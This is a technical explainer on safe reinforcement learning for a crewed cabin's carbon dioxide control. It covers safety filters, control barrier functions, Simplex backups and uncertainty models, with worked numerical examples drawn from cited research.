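Engineers can use a cost budget to limit the probability of any unsafe step if they choose the costs carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe state a cost of 1 − δ/n and each safe state a cost of −δ/n, and requires the expected total to be zero or less. Without discounting, this is the same as requiring the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most δ. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than that number, so it is also at most δ.

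A budget of δ expected unsafe steps per run is more cautious than a limit of δ on the chance of failure. Suppose δ is 0.01, and a controller breaks the ceiling in one run out of 200, for ten steps. Its chance of failure is 0.005, which is acceptable, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which exceeds the budget.

A stricter alternative is to require every run to stay within the budget with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) imposes this requirement during training as well. When a guarantee applies matters as much as how the limit is defined. Wachi and colleagues list many methods for expected-cost budgets that learn by acting on the plant, but only one guarantees safety during training. Several others guarantee it only after learning has converged, which doesn't protect people aboard during training.

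### Penalties in the reward

Under a penalty, a learner loses points for causing harm but can still choose to cause it. If an hour of reduced fan power earns 6 points and the resulting breach of the ceiling loses 5, the highest-scoring policy breaches the ceiling.

A larger penalty can fix that calculation, but a new learner still has to find out which commands lead to a breach. Without a model of the plant, it can do so only by causing one. In the 2001 simulation, the 10,000-point penalty came only once the mission was lost, and a larger one would have come just as late. Penalties work better in a simulator, where the first breach hurts nobody, or with a model good enough to predict a breach before the controller sends the command.

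## Recoverable states, backup controllers and safety filters

In the 2001 habitat simulation, a mission could become impossible to save hours before it broke a limit. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this kind of situation as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Engineers therefore have to determine how early a trial must stop, which depends on what could rescue the plant and how long the rescue would take.

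### Within the limit but too late

Suppose the example cabin has a backup scrubber that needs 30 minutes to start. Engineers plan for the case where the main scrubber has failed, so nothing removes carbon dioxide meanwhile. They allow for a crew output of up to 0.200 kg an hour, a little above the average of 0.173. The crew can then add 100 g in 30 minutes, and since each mmHg corresponds to 239 g, the pressure can rise by

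100/239 ≈ 0.42 mmHg

The highest pressure from which the backup can still keep the cabin at or below its 3 mmHg ceiling is therefore about 2.58 mmHg.

A carbon dioxide pressure of 2.8 mmHg is within the limit, but if the main scrubber fails at that point, the backup can't start soon enough to keep it there. The pressure can reach the limit in 14 minutes and 3.22 mmHg by the time the backup is running. Even if all four astronauts are asleep, it will still exceed the limit, reaching about 3.03 mmHg.

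For a state to count as recoverable, the backup has to succeed from there whatever the allowed disturbances do. The figure of 2.58 mmHg applies when the backup is off. Once someone has switched it on, less time remains for the pressure to rise, so a higher pressure is acceptable. If the backup needs another τ hours, the cabin is recoverable when

p + 0.836·τ ≤ 3

where 0.836 is the fastest allowed rise in mmHg an hour (200/239). With ten minutes to go, the highest recoverable pressure is 2.86 mmHg. Once the backup is running it is 3, provided that the backup can remove at least 0.200 kg an hour.

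Control engineers call a set of states control-invariant if some controller can keep the plant inside it indefinitely. The cabin states that satisfy the inequality form such a set, because starting the backup, or letting it finish starting, never breaks the inequality. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such a set with the larger set of "admissible" states, which only have to be within the limits. Looking one step ahead would not reveal the difference here, because from 2.8 mmHg with the backup off, the cabin stays admissible for two more six-minute steps.

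The highest recoverable CO2 pressure depends as much on the allowed disturbances as on the backup controller. By NASA's figures, one astronaut exercising hard gives off 300 g of CO2 an hour, more than the 200 g allowed for all four. If the other three are asleep, the total is about 383 g an hour and the highest recoverable pressure drops to 2.20 mmHg. Engineers would have to use that lower figure or rule out hard exercise during trials.

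### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety for a learner that is unsure how its surroundings work. They suppose that an operator may recall the learner at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

Pr(the learner gets home after a recall at T) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty. A robot helicopter can't undo a crash, but most earlier exploration methods assumed that a learner can get from any state to any other and so eventually undo every mistake.

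Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions fail, and each failure has a counterpart in the cabin. A list of safe states and actions does not account for risks that add up through repetition, such as the small risk each time a fan motor has to restart. It is also not enough for a way back to exist in every possible case. If one fault requires opening a valve and another requires closing it, a controller that cannot tell the faults apart has no reliable plan. Planning for the average case fails too. If the backup is equally likely to need 10 minutes or 50, the average of 30 gives a limit of 2.58 mmHg, but a backup that needs 50 minutes can rescue the cabin only from 2.30 mmHg or below.

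Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. An ordinary exploration method soon drove the rover into a crater, where it got stuck. Over 15,000 steps, the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) fell by 3,214 with that method. It fell by 7,680 with δ set to 0.98, and by 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Some safety made the rover learn more, because a stuck rover could not observe new terrain. But it learned most when δ allowed a 30% chance of not getting home, a risk no crew could accept.

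Returning to the starting state is also an imperfect goal for a cabin. The crew could breathe foul air on the way back, and a trial that uses up an absorbent canister can never restore that state. A recoverable cabin has to stay within its limits throughout the rescue, but it may end in any state that the backup controller can sustain.

### Reachability analysis

Engineers can find the recoverable states by working backwards from the limit. In the cabin, the pressure can rise by at most 0.084 mmHg in a six-minute step. The highest acceptable pressure is 3 mmHg with the backup running, 2.92 one step before it runs, then 2.83, 2.75, 2.67 and, five steps before, 2.58.

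Reachability analysis does the same for plants with more variables. A computer divides the possible states into a grid and removes every cell that breaks a limit. It then removes each cell where, whatever the command, an allowed disturbance could push the plant into a removed cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more cells to remove. Apart from grid errors, the remaining cells are the largest control-invariant set within the limits, so no backup could protect more states.

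The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the cabin's two variables (pressure and time until the backup runs) give a grid of 10,000 cells, while six variables give a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical maximum at six variables. A station that tracks carbon dioxide, oxygen, humidity and temperature in two modules has eight.

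A neural network can approximate the answer for larger plants, but without a guarantee. In the same paper's tests on a simulated car, a filter based on such a network made violations much rarer during training. A second filter, which simulated the backup manoeuvre before allowing each command, had no violations. The backup manoeuvre was to brake to a stop, after which the car stayed safe. A cabin has no equivalent safe stop, because the crew keep using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide.

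### Control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the learner and the plant, checks each command, and alters or replaces any that could lead out of the recoverable states. One common type relies on a control barrier function: a number h, calculated from the state, that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. As Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, explain, the filter requires every command to satisfy an inequality, which in its simplest form is

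dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never falls below zero. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the learner proposed:

minimise (u − u_learner)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

In the cabin, h can be 2.58 − p. The earlier model gives dp/dt = g − k·u·p, and g is now 0.836 in the worst case. If half fan speed still holds the pressure at 2 mmHg with the crew's average output, k is 0.725. The inequality then sets a minimum fan speed:

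u ≥ (0.836 − α(2.58 − p)) / (0.725·p)

With α at 1 per hour, the minimum speed is 18% at 2.0 mmHg, 38% at 2.4 and 45% at 2.58. If the learner proposes 40%, the filter leaves it unchanged at 2.0 and 2.4 mmHg and raises it to 45% at 2.58.

With h = 3 − p, the filter would let the learner hold the cabin at 2.8 mmHg, because a working fan can keep it there. Only the boundary at 2.58 mmHg leaves time to start the backup if the fan fails.

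Sometimes no permitted command satisfies the inequality. The fan cannot exceed 100%, so if dust cut the scrubber's effectiveness by more than about 55%, full speed would no longer hold the pressure at 2.58 mmHg and the small optimisation would have no solution. This cannot happen with a proper barrier function, because its definition requires that at least one permitted command satisfy the inequality at every point in the safe set. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call finding such a function for a nonlinear plant with limited commands the main difficulty of the method.

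The filter also depends on its model of the plant. If k is really 0.58, a fifth lower than assumed, a fan speed of 45% lets the pressure rise past 2.58 at about 0.16 mmHg an hour. Taylor and colleagues tested this kind of error on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, by changing its mass and electrical properties by up to 15%. The filter with the uncorrected model failed to keep it safe. They then learned a correction over repeated runs, first in simulation and then on a real Segway. By the end the vehicle behaved safely, but in a crewed system the early runs could endanger the crew. For a crewed cabin, engineers could instead use the lowest plausible value of k, which requires a trustworthy model of the uncertainty.

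A barrier filter enforces only the limits engineers write into it. In a quadrotor task where the filter covered every limit, *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for two methods that relied on penalties. In a harder quadrotor task, violations stayed close to the level of an unfiltered learner because they occurred on limits the filter left out. Similarly, a filter that covers only carbon dioxide would not stop a learner from making the cabin too humid.

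### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the recoverable set. It admits a command only if it can find a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe. The version of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, repeats these steps:

1. Take the learner's proposed command and the present state.
2. Search for a sequence of commands that keeps the predicted plant within its limits and finishes in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep it safe from then on. The first command should be as close as possible to the learner's.
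3. Send only the first command, then measure the state and start again.
4. If the search fails, follow the remainder of the last successful plan, and then hand over to the known controller.

In the cabin, the terminal safe set could consist of all states with the backup running and the pressure at or below 3 mmHg. Suppose the learner commands the fan to stop for six minutes to measure how fast the pressure rises. If the pressure starts at 2.45 mmHg, it could reach 2.53 during the test and 2.95 by the time the backup is running, so the filter allows the test. If it starts at 2.55, it could reach 3.05, so the filter changes the command as little as it can, running the fan at nearly 30% instead of stopping it. The backup normally stays off in either case, because the filter only checks that starting it would keep the pressure at or below 3 mmHg.

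The fourth step works as long as the model is right, because the old plan already ended safely and so the rest of it does too. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. For example, a recalibrated sensor might show that the cabin is at 2.65 mmHg, too high for any plan that relies on the backup to stay below the ceiling. They add a second optimisation that always has a solution, because it penalises breaking limits instead of forbidding it, and that steers the plant back to where the original filter works. *FAITH* (2026) takes a similar approach with a humanoid robot: when the filter finds no safe command, it aims for the lowest predicted peak of harm, so that a robot that is going to fall does so away from a protected area. If the main scrubber is healthy, the cabin's best command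 at 2.65 mmHg is full fan speed, which brings the pressure back to 2.58 in about four minutes. If the scrubber has failed, the least harmful option is to start the backup at once, which still breaks the limit but keeps the peak to about 3.07.

Predictive filters can also be too cautious. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that rely on a backup and find that all three can be too cautious for the same reason. Each checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, so it may intervene even when the learner's commands would have kept the plant safe. One of the three, model predictive shielding, allows one step of the learner's command only if the backup would work immediately afterwards. Another, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the learner could stay in control before a successful switch to the backup. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper doesn't intervene in any state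 where model predictive shielding wouldn't, and that it may intervene in fewer states overall.

Gatekeeper's extra freedom may put the crew at risk if equipment fails. Suppose a learner plans to slow the cabin fan for six minutes, letting the pressure rise to 2.62 mmHg, and then run it fast until the pressure is down to 2.3. Model predictive shielding would reject this plan, because at 2.62 the backup would be too late. Gatekeeper could accept it, because the backup would work again once the pressure had fallen. But that assumes the fan will work as predicted. If it failed at 2.62, the crew could not be rescued in time, so in this case the more cautious filter also protects against equipment failure.

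### Tests in simulation and on robots

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) tests X-MPSC, a predictive filter that learns its own model of the plant. The model consists of five neural networks trained on 8,000 measurements from a safe but mediocre controller, equivalent to less than three minutes of operation. Each network predicts a range of possible future states. The filter allows a command only if the ranges from all five networks stay within the limits and end in the terminal safe set.

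In four simulated tasks, the filter had far fewer limit violations than most of the learning methods in the comparison. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, to none on a pendulum and almost none on a drone. The filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps in most cases, but in about 39% in the worst case, a two-jointed arm.

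A learned model can be confidently wrong where it has little data, and a filter may plan straight through such regions. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, added a rule that plans must stay where the networks largely agree. They compared their filter, UPSi, with X-MPSC on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Training steps with no plan, X-MPSC | Training steps with no plan, UPSi | Time per search, UPSi |
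|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Pole on a cart | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 10–26 s |

UPSi also broke fewer limits during training, and the learners performed about equally well. However, the tested version simplified the calculations in ways that removed the method's formal guarantee. If the search kept failing until the last good plan ran out, the program applied the learner's own command unfiltered. A crewed system should hand over to a backup controller at that point.

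A 26-second search is too slow for a real drone, which needs a new command many times a second, but quick enough for a cabin controlled in six-minute steps. Predictive filters may therefore suit slow systems such as life support better than the fast robots on which researchers usually test them.

Hardware tests have become more common since 2025. *ORN-CBF* (2025) describes a filter with a learned barrier function that ran 200 times a second on board a small ground robot. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that the robot completed all ten obstacle courses with this filter, while the best unfiltered planner completed seven. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which should not happen in theory, but an extra margin around the obstacles prevented collisions. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a predictive filter for a four-legged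 robot moved planned footsteps off objects and into the gaps between them. The filter ran on an external computer, and the robot completed every hardware run. When the filter predicted further ahead, it intervened less aggressively.

None of these robots carried anyone, and there were few trials. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. *FAITH* gives no safety statistics for its humanoid.

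### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers can also replace the whole controller when necessary instead of altering the learner's commands. The Simplex architecture does this with three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers have to verify the backup and the monitor, but not the learner. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture originated as a way to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. *GURU* (2026) lists uses in aircraft flight control and in spacecraft. The safety trips on the X-62A, a crewed test aircraft that has flown learned controllers, follow the same principle.

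A monitor that checks the cabin every six minutes must act before 2.58 mmHg, and because the pressure could rise by 0.08 between checks, it should end a trial at 2.50. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the monitor to hand control back to the learning controller once the system is safe and stable. In the cabin, it might be sensible to wait until the pressure has stayed below 2.2 mmHg for an hour, since handing back control at 2.49 could cause rapid switching between controllers.

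Filters have a related problem called chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes cases where a controller repeatedly commands actions that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them, which makes the plant oscillate. In a cabin, this could wear out the fan motor.

Simplex can also be too cautious, because the learner may operate only where the backup is certain to succeed. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) widen that region for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers to suit the conditions. They report that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. A second backup could also help in the cabin. If the crew could bring an absorbent canister into use within five minutes,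 the recoverable limit would rise from 2.58 to 2.93 mmHg, but each rescue would use up part of a supply that nobody can refill.

### Faults that a filter hides

A safety filter can make a poor learner look competent. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 learners, some with various kinds of protection and some without, and then tested them with the protection on and off. In one simulated task, learners had to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that fell as they approached. One group had come to depend on the Simplex-style backup it trained with, succeeding in 92% of tests with the backup on and 34% with it off.

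In the cabin, a learner might propose a fan speed of 20% all day while a barrier filter keeps raising it. The air would stay just below 2.58 mmHg and no alarm would sound, but the learner would have learned nothing about running a scrubber. The crew would also remain at the edge of the recoverable states, with no margin for even a small error in the model. A record of violations alone would not show this, so engineers would also need to log how often the filter intervenes and by how much. In the drone tests of Frauenknecht and colleagues, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the commands after training, though many of the changes may have been tiny.

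One remedy is to penalise the learner whenever the filter corrects it. This had mixed results in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments. In a three-dimensional version of the docking task, learners trained with a penalty succeeded about equally often with the backup on (89%) and off (92%). In the two-dimensional version, the gap narrowed but remained, with 73% succeeding with the backup on and 46% with it off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues scaled the penalty with the size of the correction. In simulation and on a small real drone, training with the filter and this penalty prevented violations during training and reduced chattering.

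Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues regard a learner's dependence on its safety filter as harmless if the filter always stays on. That is reasonable for a laboratory drone, but on a six-month crewed mission the filter's computer or sensor may fail while the learner is in control. The learner should therefore also pass simulator tests with the filter off.

### When the backup fails

All these methods assume that the backup works as specified. If the backup scrubber took 45 minutes to start instead of 30, the highest recoverable pressure would be 2.37 mmHg, and a monitor set at 2.50 mmHg would act too late. Engineers therefore need to test the backup regularly while the main scrubber is working.

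A second copy of the same equipment may fail for the same reason as the first. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Two scrubbers that draw air through the same dusty inlet could clog together. A shared sensor is just as dangerous. If it reads 0.2 mmHg too low, the monitor ends the trial only when the true pressure reaches 2.70 mmHg.

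Even an independent backup sometimes fails to start. Suppose engineers plan 20 trials, each with a 10% chance of needing the backup, and the backup fails on one start in a hundred. The chance that the crew will at some point need it and not get it is then at most

20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%

Engineers can remove most of this risk by starting the backup before each trial and keeping it idling. If it fails to start, they cancel the trial while the main scrubber is still running normally. If it does start, the 30-minute delay disappears and the recoverable limit rises from 2.58 mmHg almost to the ceiling. Idling uses power and causes some wear on the machine the crew would depend on in an emergency.

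## How an uncertainty model bounds a trial

Suppose a learning controller is about to run the cabin's scrubber at an untried low-power setting for 90 minutes. Whether the backup could still make the cabin safe afterwards depends on how much carbon dioxide the scrubber removes at that setting. Nobody has measured this, so engineers need to estimate the least it might plausibly remove.

An uncertainty model supplies such figures. It describes which plant behaviours remain plausible, given prior knowledge and the data so far. It always rests on some assumption. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown plant. The main kinds of model differ in what they assume and what they cost:

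| Kind of model | What engineers must assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set or interval of possible plants | The true plant is in the set | Every plan has to suit the worst plant in the set, however unlikely |
| Gaussian process | The plant's response is smooth, to a stated degree | The smoothness is hard to know, and calculations slow down as data accumulate |
| Ensemble of neural networks | The networks disagree wherever they may be wrong | Training several networks, with no guarantee |
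| Simulator with an error bound | The simulator's error never exceeds the bound | Enough tests on real hardware to justify the bound |

### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains however much data the controller collects. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives the example of a sensor. Its random errors persist from one reading to the next, but a bias is epistemic, so engineers can reduce it by adding more accurate data.

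Uncertainty about the scrubber's average removal rate at the new setting is epistemic, so a trial can reduce it. The fluctuations around that average are noise that more trials won't remove, so engineers have to leave a margin for them in every trial.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can find structure in what looked like noise. For example, the jumps in carbon dioxide when crew members exercise look random until the controller is given their exercise schedule, which lets it predict most of them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the richer model may need more data to fit, so some of the noise becomes epistemic uncertainty.

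More data of the same kind may not help either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. A hidden coin flip decides what happens under condition B, but all the data come from condition A, where the outcomes are random and unrelated to the coin. No number of observations under A reduces the uncertainty about B, though a single observation under B removes it. If a small share of the data comes from B, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share.

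The cabin fan that has never run above 70% presents the same problem. Young advises that an uncertainty model should distinguish a need for more data from a need for different data. Only a need for different data is a reason to run a new kind of trial.

### Sets of possible plants

The most direct uncertainty model is a list or range of plants consistent with the data. A command is acceptable if it would keep every one of them within its limits. Choosing commands this way is called robust optimisation.

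A team at Google applied it to data-centre cooling. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, wanted to learn how fan speed and water flow affect air temperature without letting the air get too warm. They assumed a linear plant,

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

where x is the state, u is the command, and A and B are unknown matrices. They also assumed that engineers know one command that is safe to hold from any normal starting state, such as high fan speed and plenty of cold water. The method then works as follows:

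1. Estimate A and B from the data, and calculate a distance ε such that the true values lie within ε of the estimates with, say, 95% confidence.
2. Draw a small ball of commands around the safe one.
3. Search for the worst case: the plant within ε of the estimate, and the sequence of commands from the ball, that together push the temperature highest over the next 20 steps.
4. If even that case respects the limit, double the ball's radius and search again. Otherwise, try a smaller radius.
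5. Explore freely inside the largest ball that passes, then update the estimates and repeat.

For a single step, the worst case is the ordinary prediction plus ε times the length of the combined vector of state and command, so larger commands need a larger margin.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables. The method needed an accurate model from the start. Once the possible error exceeded 2.15% of the model's size, the ball shrank to the single command already known to be safe. Holding one command teaches the learner little about the others, so the initial accuracy would have to come from ground tests or from variations that engineers already trust.

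The learner also explored faster when it drew new balls around commands on the edges of old ones. After 20,000 steps, the bound on the model's error was 0.0224 with several balls and 0.0305 with one. The actual error with several balls was 0.0045, so the learner kept a margin about five times larger than it needed. On a single real unit, 20,000 steps would take 166 hours. A data centre can split those steps among many units, but a spacecraft may have only one or two scrubbers.

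Two simplifications matter for a crew. The experiments checked only that the expected temperature stayed within the limit, so noise could still push the actual temperature above it. The search for the worst case was also approximate, so it could have missed a dangerous plant in the set.

### SHERPA

Some machines have no command that is safe to hold from every state. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents SHERPA, an algorithm for such machines that looks for a temporary backup at every step. It uses a bounding model, which predicts a range for each state variable instead of a single value. SHERPA assumes that the learner can sense danger a short distance ahead, as a drone might sense a wall.

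De Buysscher (2021), in *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics*, sets out the steps:

1. The learner proposes a command, and SHERPA calculates the range of states it could lead to.
2. If any part of that range lies outside the states already known to be safe, SHERPA rejects the command and asks for another.
3. Otherwise, it searches for a backup: a sequence of commands that stays among the known safe states and ends close to a state the plant has already visited.
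4. If it finds one, it stores the backup and sends the proposed command. If it reaches its search limit without finding one, it follows the last backup it stored.

A plant that returns to a familiar state can repeat what it did there before. But it only gets close to that state, and the acceptable distance is chosen empirically. The method therefore does not provide the guaranteed margins that a crew needs according to the 2001 argument.

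Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* that ranges also widen quickly. Suppose the scrubber removes between 0.090 and 0.210 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, and the crew produce between 0.110 (all asleep) and 0.200 kg. If the cabin's carbon dioxide pressure starts at 2.0 mmHg, it could be anywhere from 1.58 to 2.46 mmHg after an hour and from 1.16 to 2.92 mmHg after two. If the cabin has so far stayed between 1.9 and 2.1 mmHg, a backup with either range would not count as a return to a familiar state.

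The 2016 paper assumes that the bounding model stays valid over time. For a scrubber that clogs, the range would have to be even wider to include all the wear expected before the next update. Mannucci and colleagues tested SHERPA on a simplified simulated drone. They needed an extended version, OptiSHERPA, for more complex dynamics, and tested it on a simulated aircraft holding its altitude.

### Gaussian processes

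Unlike a set, a Gaussian process distinguishes more likely behaviours from less likely ones. For every possible input z (a state together with a command), it gives a predicted output and a standard deviation. It needs a kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs at two inputs should be. With a typical kernel, the scrubber's performance at 40% fan speed is expected to be very similar to that at 45% and less similar to that at 90%.

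Before any data, the model predicts μ₀(z) with a standard deviation of σ₀(z). After n measurements the prediction, or posterior mean, is

μₙ(z) = μ₀(z) + qᵀ(C + vI)⁻¹(y − m)

and the posterior variance is

σₙ²(z) = σ₀²(z) − qᵀ(C + vI)⁻¹q

Here y lists the measurements and m lists what the model had predicted for them. The kernel gives q, the covariances between z and the measured inputs, and C, the covariances among the measured inputs. The variance of the noise is v, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction moves furthest towards the measurements, and the uncertainty shrinks most, where the measured inputs resemble z and the noise is small.

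Suppose the kernel gives the scrubber's performance at 40% and 45% fan speed a correlation of 0.8, and the standard deviation at 40% is 0.020 kg an hour. Even knowing the performance at 45% exactly would reduce the standard deviation at 40% only to 0.012 kg an hour. With a correlation of 0.2, it would stay at almost 0.020.

The measured values y do not appear in the formula for the variance. Engineers can therefore calculate how much they would learn from a trial before they run it, which helps them choose between trials. But a surprising result doesn't widen the bounds unless someone revises the kernel or the noise level.

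### The confidence multiplier

To turn a prediction into a bound, engineers widen it by a number of standard deviations, β, called the confidence multiplier:

μₙ(z) − β·σₙ(z) ≤ f(z) ≤ μₙ(z) + β·σₙ(z)

where f(z) is the true response. An uncertainty model is calibrated if its bounds contain the truth as often as it says. For a single prediction with normally distributed error, a β of 3 leaves about a 0.1% chance that the truth lies below the lower bound. A learner that picks its own trials needs more than this, because it may go looking for exactly the setting where the model is wrong. Vignola and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds for every input and at every stage of learning at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

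β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

Each term has a practical meaning:

- B is the smoothness bound. It limits how large and how irregular the gap between the true response and the initial prediction can be, on a scale that the kernel defines.
- γ is the information gain, the most that the planned number of measurements could reduce the uncertainty. If all of them are at one setting, it is the logarithm of the factor by which the standard deviation shrinks.
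- δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails anywhere, at any time.
- d is the number of quantities the model predicts.

With B = 1, γ = 1, δ = 0.01 and one predicted quantity, β is about 4.6. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises β to 5.2, while doubling B raises it to 5.6. The crew's safety therefore depends more on the engineers' assumption about smoothness than on the failure probability they choose.

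B is the hardest term to find. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a concrete value is rarely available, although all the safety guarantees depend on it. The paper proposes estimating B from how quickly the model's errors shrink as data accumulate. The faster approximation in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) still requires B, and adds a term for the approximation error.

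The bound also depends on an assumption about the noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) splits the bound into a part from unexplored inputs, proportional to B, and a part from noise, which it derives for several kinds of noise. If engineers know only the variance of the noise, making δ a hundred times smaller makes the noise part ten times larger. If they know that extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, the increase is far smaller.

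A bound that holds with certainty would suit the 2001 argument better than one that holds with probability 1 − δ. Such bounds exist for noise with a known maximum size, but Teutsch and colleagues consider them generally too conservative. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) gives a tight bound with the same "mean plus or minus" structure. This bound removes the accepted chance of failure, but engineers must be sure that no reading is ever off by more than the stated maximum.

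Calibration is easier to check for single predictions than for the whole function. If a model gives 99% bounds for individual measurements, about 99 of 100 new measurements should fall inside them. The formula for β is meant to ensure that all the bounds hold together in at least 99 of 100 comparable sets of data. One spacecraft produces only one set, so its records could show that a bound failed but could not confirm the 99% rate.

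### Ensembles and simulators

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data and many state variables, so engineers often use an ensemble instead. They train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points and treat the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The X-MPSC safety filter uses five networks in this way.

Vignola and colleagues similarly use several models, and a new policy must satisfy the safety limit in every one. In their theory, the models are random draws from a Gaussian process, with enough draws that at least one is likely to be close to the real plant. This can require a very large number of draws, though far fewer were enough in their experiments. On two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within its limit throughout learning, while a version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both.

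They also tried an ensemble on a small remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to drive around a pile of tyres. The learner began with recorded driving data and improved on its starting policy while staying within the limit. The average-only version lost more energy in collisions. In all these tests the limit applied only to the expected cost of a run.

The networks in an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout. The groups' disagreement, measured on the same scale, fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training continued. The networks had converged on the same answer, but their agreement was not evidence that they had seen the relevant data. In a separate test with too little data to settle the answer, the disagreement depended on how widely the networks'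 initial settings were scattered. Doubling the scatter would quadruple the variance of the predictions with no change in the data.

A simulator can provide an uncertainty model before the crew boards. In Vignola and colleagues' framework, the simulator's output serves as the initial prediction μ₀, and B represents how far the real plant may depart from it. Learning can begin only if this range of possible plants is narrow enough that at least one policy is safe for all of them. In the cabin, a simulator might predict that the low-power setting removes 0.150 kg an hour, with a stated error of at most 0.060. Engineers could justify that error bound by comparing the simulator with scrubbers on the ground, including worn ones. Obtaining the bound requires no trial aboard, but it doesn't improve unless someone collects new data.

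### How long the cabin trial may last

Suppose a Gaussian process gives the same prediction for the low-power setting, 0.150 kg an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.020. With β at 3, the least the scrubber might remove is

0.150 − 3 × 0.020 = 0.090 kg an hour

The crew may produce up to 0.200 kg an hour, so carbon dioxide could build up by 0.110 kg an hour. The cabin starts at 2.0 mmHg and has room for 239 g before it reaches its ceiling of 3. The backup needs 100 g of that room while it starts, which is why the recoverable limit is 2.58 mmHg. That leaves 139 g for the trial:

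139/110 ≈ 1.26 hours, or 76 minutes

A safety filter would therefore block the 90-minute trial. The pressure could be 2.69 mmHg by the end, and if the scrubber then failed, the pressure could reach 3.11 mmHg before the backup was running.

Shorter trials can supply the missing data. Suppose engineers measure the removal rate over ten-minute periods, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.040 kg an hour. Three 70-minute trials, each starting from 2.0 mmHg, give 21 measurements. For repeated measurements at one setting, the formula for the variance simplifies to

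1/σₙ² = 1/0.020² + 21/0.040² = 15,625

so the standard deviation falls to 0.008. If the average prediction is still 0.150, the least the scrubber might remove is now 0.126 kg an hour, and a trial may last 113 minutes. The filter can allow the 90-minute trial, which would end at 2.46 mmHg at worst.

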